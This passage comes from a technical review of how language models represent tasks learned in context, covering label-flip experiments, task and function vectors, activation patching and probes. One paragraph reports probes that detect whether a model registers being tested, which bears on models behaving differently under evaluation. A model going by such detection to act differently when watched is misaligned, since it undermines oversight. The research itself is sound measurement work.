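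This is good evidence that the ability to use new pairings grows with scale. The flat results for random labels are more ambiguous, because a larger model might both recognise tasks better and be misled more by wrong pairs, and these effects could cancel out. The abstract-label prompts also lacked the natural wording of the other prompts, so the label names were not the only difference. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) associates the two processes with different attention heads, which a later section on removing components discusses.

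### Telling the explanations apart

If random labels don't change a model's accuracy, the model may be ignoring the pairing, or it may use the pairing but still settle on the familiar task because random pairs do not consistently favour any alternative. Other conditions can distinguish these explanations. The table gives the expected accuracy for three idealised systems, scored against the usual labels in the first two rows and against the demonstrated mapping in the last two.

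| Condition | Ignores the pairing | Uses the pairing to choose among known tasks | Learns new mappings from the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | High | Usually high | Near chance |
| Flipped labels | High | High, unless the reversed task is also known | Far below chance |
| Arbitrary labels | Chance | High, if it can match the labels to familiar categories | High |
| Invented mapping | Chance | Chance | High |

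In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the prompt and scored the answers against the usual labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers, so it had largely adopted the reversed mapping. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Small models generally changed little, as we would expect if they ignored how the prompt paired inputs with labels.

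More recent work confirms that flipped labels are difficult for small open-weight models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight labelled film reviews as demonstrations. Accuracy was 92.5% with true labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. It would have stayed near 92% if the model had ignored how reviews were paired with labels, and dropped to about 8% if the model had learned the reversal. So the pairing affected the answers, but the model did not learn the reversed task.

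The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted, so the experiment partly measures whether the model follows instructions or examples when they conflict.

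More demonstrations help somewhat. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to follow flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Kossen and colleagues found that performance on flipped labels eventually levelled off, and that extra instructions improved it but did not fully solve the problem.

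*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels, including some with around a billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible. The paper's evidence is that accuracy on the flipped labels rose with more demonstrations, and a model that starts out giving the usual answer nearly every time can improve a great deal and still be below chance.

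Pairs with flipped labels also contradict what the model has already learned about the labels. A model that is good at using pairs could still fail because that earlier learning is strong. Wei and colleagues found signs of this in Google's PaLM models. With flipped labels, the versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance, whereas the ordinary versions went as low as 31%. Yet the instruction-trained versions did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Instruction training had made them better at using pairs but also more reliant on the ordinary meanings of the labels.

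A model that succeeds with arbitrary labels must be using the pairing of inputs and labels, but it may still depend on recognition. If it recognises film reviews, it only has to work out that "foo" stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues accept that some of what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

Invented mappings are the strongest test. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in any training data. Llama 2 models had to tell which of the two had written a message. They did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models may have known about authorship tasks in general, but they could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

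Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, disguised the inputs instead, by replacing some of the words with unrelated ones. In one version each word always had the same substitute, and in the other the substitute changed at random every time. Recognition should help equally in both versions, so they treated the difference in accuracy as a measure of learning. With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on product reviews with fixed substitutes and 64.7% with random ones. The gap was smaller on most other tasks and sometimes disappeared, and it was no larger in a 70-billion-parameter model.

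### Misleading instructions

Researchers can change instructions in a similar way. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models whether one sentence followed from another, using instructions that were helpful, misleading or irrelevant. Without demonstrations, T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar question would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about the inflections of Middle English replaced the instruction.

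T0++ must have got the task from something other than the instruction, perhaps from the presence of two related sentences and a yes-or-no answer. But on average it did better with helpful instructions than with any other kind. GPT-3, given 16 demonstrations, did practically as well with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with helpful ones. Many of the paper's other results come from models whose weights the researchers had updated on the examples, so they are not evidence about in-context learning.

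These models are old, and developers now train models much more heavily to follow instructions, so the scores probably no longer apply. The control is still useful. If a model answers "dirty" to "Give the opposite of: clean", researchers should check that its answer changes when the instruction asks for a plural or a translation. Otherwise, the instruction may not have affected the answer.

### Signs of a badly designed test

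Some faults make the results of these experiments hard to interpret:

- The demonstrations reveal the possible answers, and the only comparison is with a prompt that has no demonstrations. Any improvement may then come from knowing which labels to choose from.
- The test data were publicly available before the model was trained. The model may have memorised the answers, or at least met the task many times.
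- All the prompts use one template. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30, and the fourfold differences in antonym accuracy that Yang and colleagues found between prompts show how misleading a single one could be.
- The supposedly neutral labels have associations of their own, as "0" did for Pan and colleagues.
- The demonstrations always come in the same order. In one of Liu's experiments, a single correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, after seven misleading ones, but had no effect when it came first.
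- The model performs near chance even on the ordinary task. Random labels then cannot hurt it much, and with flipped labels it can look better than a competent model that keeps giving the usual answers. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) notes such a misleading advantage for models trained on fewer than ten examples.

### A system that only compares examples

Even a well-designed test of this kind cannot show that a model holds the task as a state. Consider a system that compares the query with every demonstration and gives each label the score

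*score(label) = sum of similarity(query, input) over the demonstrations with that label*

It then answers with the highest-scoring label. "Superb cast" is most similar to "superb acting", so the system answers "positive" with true labels, "negative" with flipped labels and "foo" with arbitrary ones. It could also identify the author of a private message by its resemblance to earlier ones. It would therefore pass the tests for task learning without any state that represents the task. Attention heads are well suited to this kind of comparison.

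The cipher experiment has the same limitation. "Tuesday cast" shares a word with "Tuesday acting", so the model can answer "positive" without working out that "Tuesday" stands for "superb". Fang and colleagues deliberately chose demonstrations that shared replaced words with the query. They also used the logit lens to check whether the models recovered the original words, and found only weak signs that they did.

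For antonyms, a system that copied the output of the most similar example would answer "clean" with "cold" or "small". To answer correctly, it would have to work out how "hot" is related to "cold" and apply the same relation to "clean". But it could do this separately for each query and still give the same answers as a model that had formed a single state for "opposite". Queries like "convex" would distinguish that model from a system that relied on crude resemblance, but not from one whose measure of similarity was abstract enough to treat "convex" and "hot" alike because both have opposites.

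Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Webson and Pavlick point out that someone may understand an instruction and still fail, because the task is too hard or because they ignore the instruction. Liu found a similar gap between internal information and answers in Llama-3.2-1B when every demonstration had the same wrong label. Under the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly all descriptions of dogs at layers 9 to 11, but never at layer 14. The preference for "dog" at the earlier layers may only reflect an association between words like "barks" and "dog", but it was not visible in the model's answers.

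## Moving the task into a prompt that lacks it

Patching tests more directly than changing the prompt whether a model holds the task in a single state, which prompt changes alone cannot show. Researchers save a state from the prompt "hot: cold; big: small; tall:" and insert it while the model processes "clean:" with no examples. If the model then answers "dirty", the saved state was enough to make it perform the antonym task. Two groups independently published such experiments in 2023, and much of the later research on task representations builds on them.

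### Overwriting the state at the last token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its demonstrations into something that doesn't depend on the query. They wrote the hypothesis as

*T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))*

Here T is the model's output for demonstrations S followed by a query x. A is the lower layers, which turn S into a vector θ, and f is the upper layers, which apply θ to the query. A system that answered each query by comparing it with every demonstration would not split this way, because it would need the demonstrations for each query.

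Their prompts put an arrow where the antonym prompt has a colon. For antonyms, the procedure is:

1. Give the model some antonym pairs, then a *dummy query* such as "tall" and an arrow.
2. Save the residual stream at the arrow after layer L. This is the *task vector* θ.
3. Start a new run on "clean →", with no demonstrations.
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's state with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

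The dummy query is there because the arrow's position can attend to the query even in the early layers, so θ could otherwise contain the answer to "clean". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to the query, but this worked poorly. Step 4 overwrites everything the model had computed at the arrow, so the layers above L have to get "clean" from its own position and combine it with θ. They cannot use the demonstrations, which are not in the second prompt.

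To choose L, the researchers tried different layers on a separate set of examples and kept the best. If L is too low, the arrow's state presumably does not yet represent the task. If L is too high, the state may already be starting to encode the answer for "tall", and few layers remain to process "clean". The best L was a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, although they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

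The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open-weight models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA and Pythia families plus GPT-J. Replacing the demonstrations with the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the models' accuracy. The models were right only 10–20% of the time when given neither.

On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with the bare prompt, 74% with the task vector and 80% with demonstrations. The other models scored higher with the bare prompt, up to 43% in GPT-J, so they would have achieved part of their score without the vector. Transfer was much weaker for some tasks. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with demonstrations but only 26% with the vector, and GPT-J changed every capital letter to lower case with demonstrations but only 46% with the vector.

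In another experiment, the second prompt's demonstrations showed a different task from the one the inserted vector represented. For example, one prompt paired verbs with their past tenses and received a vector for the "-ing" form. The model gave the past tense 96% of the time without the vector and the "-ing" form 95% of the time with it. The model did the inserted task less often in the other two combinations. It did so 77% of the time with a capital-letter vector in a next-letter prompt, and 78% of the time with a vector for the first item of a list in a prompt whose demonstrations gave the last.

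Hendel and colleagues conclude that the upper layers rely mainly on the vector and make little use of the demonstrations. The experiment does show that the layers above L rarely recovered the original task from the demonstrations. But the overwriting also destroyed the state that the model had built for that task, which biased the test toward the vector.

### Building a vector from attention heads

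In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last token's state over many antonym prompts and added the average to the last token's state in a bare prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A whole state contains much besides the task, so they tried to isolate the attention heads that bring the task to the last token.

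They first computed each head's average output on a task:

*ā = (1/n) · Σ a(p)*

The sum runs over n = 100 prompts for that task, each with ten correct demonstrations, and a(p) is the head's output at the last token of prompt p. Because the queries differ, the average should keep what the prompts share and lose most of what is specific to any one answer.

Next they measured how much each head contributes. They ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt such as "hot: small; big: cold; clean:", replaced one head's output with its average ā from the correct prompts, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer y:

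*indirect effect = P(y | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt)*

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.18 after the replacement. The indirect effect is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. For the query "tall", the same replacement raises the probability of "short" from 0.25 to 0.27, an effect of 0.02. The head's average effect for antonyms over these two prompts is 0.05. If its average for translation is 0.03, its average indirect effect over both tasks is 0.04.

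The true values are about this small. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average indirect effect of about 0.053, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B about 0.037. No single head comes close to restoring the task, so Todd and colleagues took the heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs:

*function vector v = Σ ā over the selected heads*

They used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Since the indirect effect is an average over many tasks, the selected heads are the same for every task. The antonym vector differs from the translation vector only in the average outputs. To test a function vector, they added it to the last token's residual stream, usually about a third of the way up the model:

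*new state = old state + v*

The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with function vector | Bare prompt | Bare prompt with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
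| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, but including the others made little difference. The bare prompt is the stricter test, because shuffled demonstrations still show the model what kind of answer to give. Averaging whole states instead of selected heads did nearly as well on GPT-J's shuffled prompts (79.5%) but failed on bare ones (9.5%).

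With bare prompts, GPT-J scored 83.2% on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. The vectors for synonyms and for the sentiment of film reviews had little effect.

Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. For example, with the vector it completed the sentence about "injure" with "heal". In one respect this is more impressive than the conflict experiment of Hendel and colleagues, because the sentence explicitly calls for a synonym and the vector was added without erasing the model's state. However, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every token the model generated. The same vectors also worked with 20 other prompt layouts, though less consistently. A later section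 examines how far task states depend on format.

### More than a list of likely answers

A vector could raise accuracy just by making typical answers more probable. For capitals, it might raise the probability of "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the model's knowledge of the query could determine which one it outputs. Todd and colleagues give several reasons to think that function vectors do more than this.

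One is a short argument about antonyms. In some word representations, adding a fixed vector takes one word to a related one, such as a country to its capital. No fixed vector can do this for opposites. It would have to satisfy

*hot + v = cold* and *cold + v = hot*

Substituting one equation into the other gives *hot + 2v = hot*, so v = 0. A single antonym vector that works in both directions must therefore act through later layers that treat "hot" and "cold" differently.

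They also applied the logit lens to the vectors. The antonym vector's top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are rarely correct answers. They then used optimisation to construct new vectors that gave the same probabilities to the top 100 words, and tested these in place of the originals. In GPT-J, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. On capitals it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so much of the original vector's effect on that task may come from making likely answers more probable.

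A vector that matched the probabilities of all roughly 50,000 words scored 39.6% on antonyms. This is weaker evidence than it seems that output words are nearly enough. GPT-J's vectors have only 4,096 dimensions, so specifying 50,000 word scores probably comes close to specifying the vector itself.

Perhaps the most convincing evidence is that the words the antonym vector promotes depend on the query, as they should if the vector represents a mapping. When the query was "static", the vector made "dynamic" about 40 times as probable and "evolving" about 55 times as probable. It hardly changed the probabilities of its own top words, making "counterpart" about 1.5 times as probable and "lesser" slightly less probable. The mapping may not be exactly "give the opposite", though, because a vector for a similar task could promote many of the same words.

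Function vectors can sometimes be combined, which is a sign that parts of a task are separable. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in this list", Todd and colleagues computed

*capital of the first + copy the last − copy the first*

In GPT-J, the resulting vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector taken directly from demonstrations of the combined task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. The same arithmetic mostly failed for antonyms, scoring 7% compared with 25% for ordinary demonstrations.

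### Where and how to insert the vector

Overwriting a state h with θ is the same as adding θ − h, so the important difference between overwriting and adding is how much of the old state remains. Adding a function vector keeps the information about the query and the layout that was already in the last token's state. Adding a whole average state counts twice everything the two prompts have in common, which could be why it worked so poorly on bare prompts. In GPT-J, overwriting gave 68% on antonyms in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, while adding an average state gave 24.3% in Todd and colleagues'. The two experiments used different words and layouts, so the method may account for only part of this gap.

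Adding a function vector also gives the model some information earlier than it would normally compute it. Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's vector at layer 9, but six of the ten heads whose outputs make up the vector are in layers 11 to 24. As a check, they instead added each head's average output at that head's own layer. The results were about the same for most tasks, but worse for translation into French and better for past tenses.

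Some researchers also change the vector's size by multiplying it by a constant before they insert it. This can turn a weak effect into a strong one, but it can also push the model's state outside its normal range, which makes success harder to interpret. Researchers who report a successful transfer should therefore give the multiplier. As with the layer, they should also say whether they chose it on different examples from those they used for the final score.

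### Choosing heads without patching

Measuring indirect effects is expensive, because each head needs its own patched run on every shuffled prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a cheaper method. They estimate what a head writes on average at a given token in ordinary text, which they call its *mean field*. For a prompt that ends in a colon, they then compute

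*r = average output at the final colon of the task prompts − mean-field output at a colon*

They select the heads with the longest vectors r. This takes one run per prompt and needs no shuffled prompts. A researcher can then insert either the sum of the selected heads' r vectors or, as Todd and colleagues did, the sum of the heads' raw average outputs.

Adler and colleagues tested both kinds of vector with both ways of selecting ten heads. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B on bare prompts, and each number in it is based on 120 tests. None of the test words appeared in the prompts the vectors came from.

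| Task | Heads chosen by indirect effect: raw outputs | Heads chosen by indirect effect: deviations | Heads chosen by deviation: raw outputs | Heads chosen by deviation: deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital of a country | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency of a country | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
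| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

In GPT-J, the two ways of choosing heads tied on all three tasks tested, which fits the abstract's description of them as comparable. In Gemma-2-2B, however, choosing by deviation picked useless heads for capitals and currencies, and choosing by indirect effect picked heads that did little for translation. A large deviation shows only that a head is doing something unusual on these prompts, which may not affect the answer. The ranking by indirect effect becomes noisy when the model can produce the right answer despite the shuffled labels, as it often can with antonyms, because no head then has much left to restore.

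In the antonym row, the sets of heads found by the two methods had only two heads in common. One set was mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the other in layers 6 to 9, yet each could make the model produce antonyms. The earlier heads may write something that the later ones normally read, or the model may represent the task in more than one form. In either case, a transfer experiment can find heads that make the model perform a task without showing that the model represents the task only there.

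### Training a vector instead of extracting one

Instead of taking a vector from the model's activations, a researcher can search for one that works. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, keep the model's weights fixed, add a vector θ to its residual stream, and use gradient descent to adjust θ until it minimises

*−log P(y | x, θ)*

where x is a bare query and y its correct answer. They tested the method on antonyms, two other word tasks and four classification tasks, with most of the reported results coming from Llama-3.1-8B.

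Trained vectors did better than extracted task vectors and function vectors at every layer. When added in the early layers, they matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with eight demonstrations, which averaged just under 80%. They also worked when added at the fourth token instead of the last, and they improved accuracy on prompts that already had demonstrations. Extracted vectors were sensitive to position and did not improve accuracy on those prompts.

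These are clear advantages for controlling a model, but they are a reason for caution when treating the results as evidence about representation. The training procedure does not use any information about what the model does when it reads demonstrations. It uses labelled examples to find any vector that produces the right answers, even one that would never occur in an ordinary run. The paper compares the method with two standard lightweight fine-tuning methods. On film reviews, the trained vector scored 92.9%, slightly more than one of them and clearly more than the other. Fine-tuning can teach a model a task it could not do before, so success of this kind shows that the model can be made to do the task, but not that it had a state for the task beforehand.

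The results for late layers illustrate the problem. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose almost all their effect in roughly the last third of the model, and inferred that they work by triggering computation in later layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues object that trained vectors still have some effect there, so a model can use one at any depth. Both findings can be true, because a vector trained for a late layer may work differently, for instance by directly raising the scores of "positive" and "negative". That would help with the classification tasks, which have short lists of labels, but not with antonyms, where every query has its own answer. The paper's layer-by-layer results average over both kinds of task.

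To link a trained vector to in-context learning, researchers would need to show that something like it is present when the model reads demonstrations. They could also train a vector for a task that the model cannot learn from demonstrations. If this vector worked as well on new queries as the first one, the training would explain its performance.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, offer a compromise. They start from the heads' average outputs on a task, as Todd and colleagues do, but train a weight for each head instead of choosing some heads and weighting them equally:

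*vector for layer ℓ = Σ (weight of head j) · (average output of head j)*

The sum covers the heads in that layer, with weights trained on shuffled-label prompts. The result can only be a mixture of things the model already computes from demonstrations, which leaves much less room for an artificial solution. In GPT-J the method trains 448 numbers, one per head. But training finds the mixture that works best, which the model may not normally use.

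### Success through an unused pathway

Searching for a direction within the model's own activations can also mislead. Researchers sometimes swap only the part of a state that lies along one direction, hoping to isolate one variable such as the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this swap can produce the expected change in output even though the model does not use that direction to carry the variable.

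A network with three hidden units is enough to see how. Its input is a number x, and it should output x:

*h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃*

Without intervention, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. We can copy the value along the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The first two units differ by (4, 0) between the runs. The part of this difference along the copied direction is (2, 2), so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

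The patch appears to succeed completely, but it did not change the unit that carries x to the output. It used the variation in a unit disconnected from the output to activate a unit that is normally inactive. Copying both units in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. It is therefore a warning sign when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching all the units that direction spans. Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in a real language model, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name.

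In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject some sound ones. Networks often spread a variable over many units, and a direction that carries it may well include a part that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it has no effect. The three-unit example is still a problem, though, because the patch there gives the right output for the wrong reason.

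Hendel and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they replace the whole state at one position and, like Todd and colleagues, do not search for a direction. Trained vectors are much more prone to it because gradient descent will use a dormant pathway if that lowers the loss. But an extracted vector can also act through an unusual pathway if researchers scale it up or insert it at a layer where it does not normally occur.

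### Controls for a transfer experiment

Each of the following controls excludes a particular explanation of a successful transfer:

- **The same prompt with nothing inserted.** This measures how often the model gets the answer anyway. On antonyms, the seven models that Hendel and colleagues tested scored between 19% and 43%.
- **A random vector of equal size.** If this also raises accuracy, the cause may be the disturbance itself. Adler and colleagues used a related control, the outputs of ten randomly chosen heads, which gave the right answer at most 1% of the time in GPT-J.
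- **Another task's vector.** This excludes a general signal such as "answer with one word". For antonyms, a synonym vector would be ideal because the inputs and the type of answer are the same. It must work for synonyms first, though, and in GPT-J it barely does.
- **A vector that carries only the likely output words.** Todd and colleagues' reconstruction from the top 100 words serves this purpose. It ruled out this explanation for antonyms much more clearly than for capitals.
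- **New queries with new answers.** These exclude a vector that has stored the answers. The answers have to be new as well as the queries, because demonstrations leave traces of their outputs. When Adler and colleagues decoded a vector for capitals from the small model GPT-2, the capitals in the demonstrations had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary. Other capitals ranked around 35, and unrelated words around 21,000.

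The scoring has to require the correct answer, not just the correct kind of answer. With its vector for capitals, GPT-2 named a capital city for all 120 test countries, but the right one only once. The vector carried the category without the mapping from country to capital. Similarly, a model that answered every antonym query with some adjective would show the category without the mapping from word to antonym.

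An extracted vector that passes these controls supports the earlier claim that a compact state is enough to make the model perform the task. The best evidence comes from tasks with short answers, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the claim holds only for the model, layer, prompts and words that the researchers tested. Davidson and colleagues also extracted function vectors from instructions, and a later section compares these vectors with those from demonstrations. A successful transfer does not show whether the model normally relies on the state. Both sets of heads succeeded in Gemma-2-2B, for example, but this does not tell us which of them, if either, the model needs.

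## Reading the task from the activations

Most transfer experiments take the model's state from the last token, where the model is about to answer. A probe can examine any token at any layer without changing the model's computation, so it can show where information about the task first appears in a prompt and how long it lasts.

### Training a probe for task identity

To test whether the state at the final colon distinguishes antonym prompts from prompts for other tasks, a researcher runs the model on many prompts for each task, saves the state at that colon after a chosen layer, and labels it with the task. A linear probe then computes one score per task from the state h:

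*score(task) = w(task) · h + b(task)*

Training adjusts w and b until the correct task usually gets the highest score. Each combination of layer and token needs its own probe.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, followed this procedure with 14 tasks and 100 states per task. They kept 25% of the states for testing, which left 1,050 for training. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Because the states have thousands of dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost any labels to the 1,050 training states, even random ones, so only accuracy on the held-out states is informative.

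If a random split of the prompts puts "hot: cold" in both halves, the probe can learn that prompts containing "hot" are antonym prompts. It is safer to divide the word pairs first and build the training and test prompts from different pairs. Probing tokens that occur in every prompt, such as colons and line breaks, also helps, because a probe at "clean" could rely on the word itself. This only partly solves the problem, since attention heads also bring information about the words to the colon.

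### What a probe may read instead of the task

A classifier given only the words of the prompt could probably tell many tasks apart, because prompts about capitals contain names of countries, translation prompts contain French, and a task that asks for a word's length has numbers as answers. To rule out vocabulary and answer type, researchers can compare tasks that share both, such as choosing the first, middle or last word of a list. For antonyms, the natural comparison is synonyms.

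Layout can skew a probe's results just as badly. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect whether the model was being tested, using benchmark questions as examples of testing and casual user requests as examples of ordinary use. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the casual requests. But when she had the user requests rewritten in benchmark layouts, such as multiple choice, it classified 94.5% of those as tests too.

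She then trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose, and this error fell to 7.2%, a large improvement. But the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. A stricter test would leave one layout out of training. For antonyms, a researcher could train on prompts with colons and arrows and test on prompts in full sentences. A later section compares states across formats more directly.

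Even small differences in a prompt's wording can change the direction found in the activations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, put the same texts in prompts with various wordings, some announcing a test and others suggesting ordinary use. For each pair of wordings, he subtracted one average activation from the other to get a direction. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Between different pairs of wordings, the similarity averaged 0.37. An antonym direction taken from a single prompt template may likewise depend partly on the template, so researchers need to use several templates.

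### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe may also succeed because it is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar could help with these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined

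*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's high control score means it could have learned nearly any labelling.

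*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word one fixed label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Success on the control isn't due to the probe alone, because activations carry information about which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

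When a probe is trained to identify the task, giving each query word a random label would test for memorisation only if the same words recurred in the test set. A control based on layout may be more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position in a similar way. It used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had picked up more than position. The equivalent for antonyms would be to shuffle the task labels among prompts with the same layout.

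### Readable at many tokens, transferable from one

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes and patching on the same prompts. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their 14 simple tasks included antonyms, capitals, translation into French, choosing a word from a list, and counting the colours or fruits among three words.

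Each example in a prompt had a "Q" and a colon before the input, then a line break, an "A" and a second colon before the answer. Once the prompt contained at least one complete example, Li and colleagues could identify the task almost perfectly from all of these layout tokens. To check whether vocabulary explained this, they trained probes on nine list tasks that used the same words, and accuracy remained high.

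That check rules out topic words, but the nine tasks also differ in length. Some use lists of three words and others lists of five, and the answers contain between one and five words, so a probe could separate several of the tasks by length alone. The most convincing comparison is among the three tasks that ask for the first, middle or last of five words, because their prompts have the same shape.

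The patching test applied Hendel and colleagues' method to each kind of layout token, moving its state to the same token in a zero-shot prompt, with the best layer chosen separately for each kind. The state at the colon before the answer restored performance on most tasks. States from the other layout tokens restored almost none, even though a probe could read the task from them. The few exceptions were mostly tasks such as choosing the first word of a list, where the answer can begin with the same token as the input.

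Li and colleagues took the state at the final colon from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the accuracy these states restored rose with the number of demonstrations, roughly in step with the accuracy of the full prompts. A single token's state can therefore combine evidence from many examples. In the Gemma models, the states for a task also tended to vary less as demonstrations were added, but in some Qwen3 models they tended to vary more.

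The two exceptions were counting colours and counting fruits. The Gemma models improved at both with more demonstrations, but inserting a state from a 32-demonstration prompt recovered less than half of the resulting accuracy. Counting also transferred poorly in Qwen3, as did translation into French and choosing the first of five words. The probes were nearly perfectly accurate over all 14 tasks, so the models' states probably did identify the counting tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model either does not condense into one state or does not restart when the state is inserted. There may also be a limit to what a single vector can carry, which a later section discusses.

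Li and colleagues describe the widespread information about the task as "inert" and the state at the final colon as active. Their experiment does not establish that the widespread information is inert, because a state that cannot restore a task on its own may still contribute in a full prompt, for instance if attention heads at the final colon use it. Researchers could test this by removing the information from the earlier tokens.

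### How long a restored task lasts

Most transfer experiments stop after one word of output. Li and colleagues also used tasks with several outputs, such as turning "fall, everybody, intact" into "rise, nobody, broken". They patched activations only at the colon before the answer and let the model continue. On some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list, the model kept performing the task through the later words, but on others its accuracy declined.

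The decline was sharpest when the answer combined different tasks. In one example, the correct answer was the antonym of the first item and the maker of the second, so "opponent, iDisk" should give "ally, Apple". After the patch, the models could give the antonym but generally failed to name the maker. This analysis used only items that the models had answered completely with eight demonstrations, so the difficulty of the second half alone does not explain the failure.

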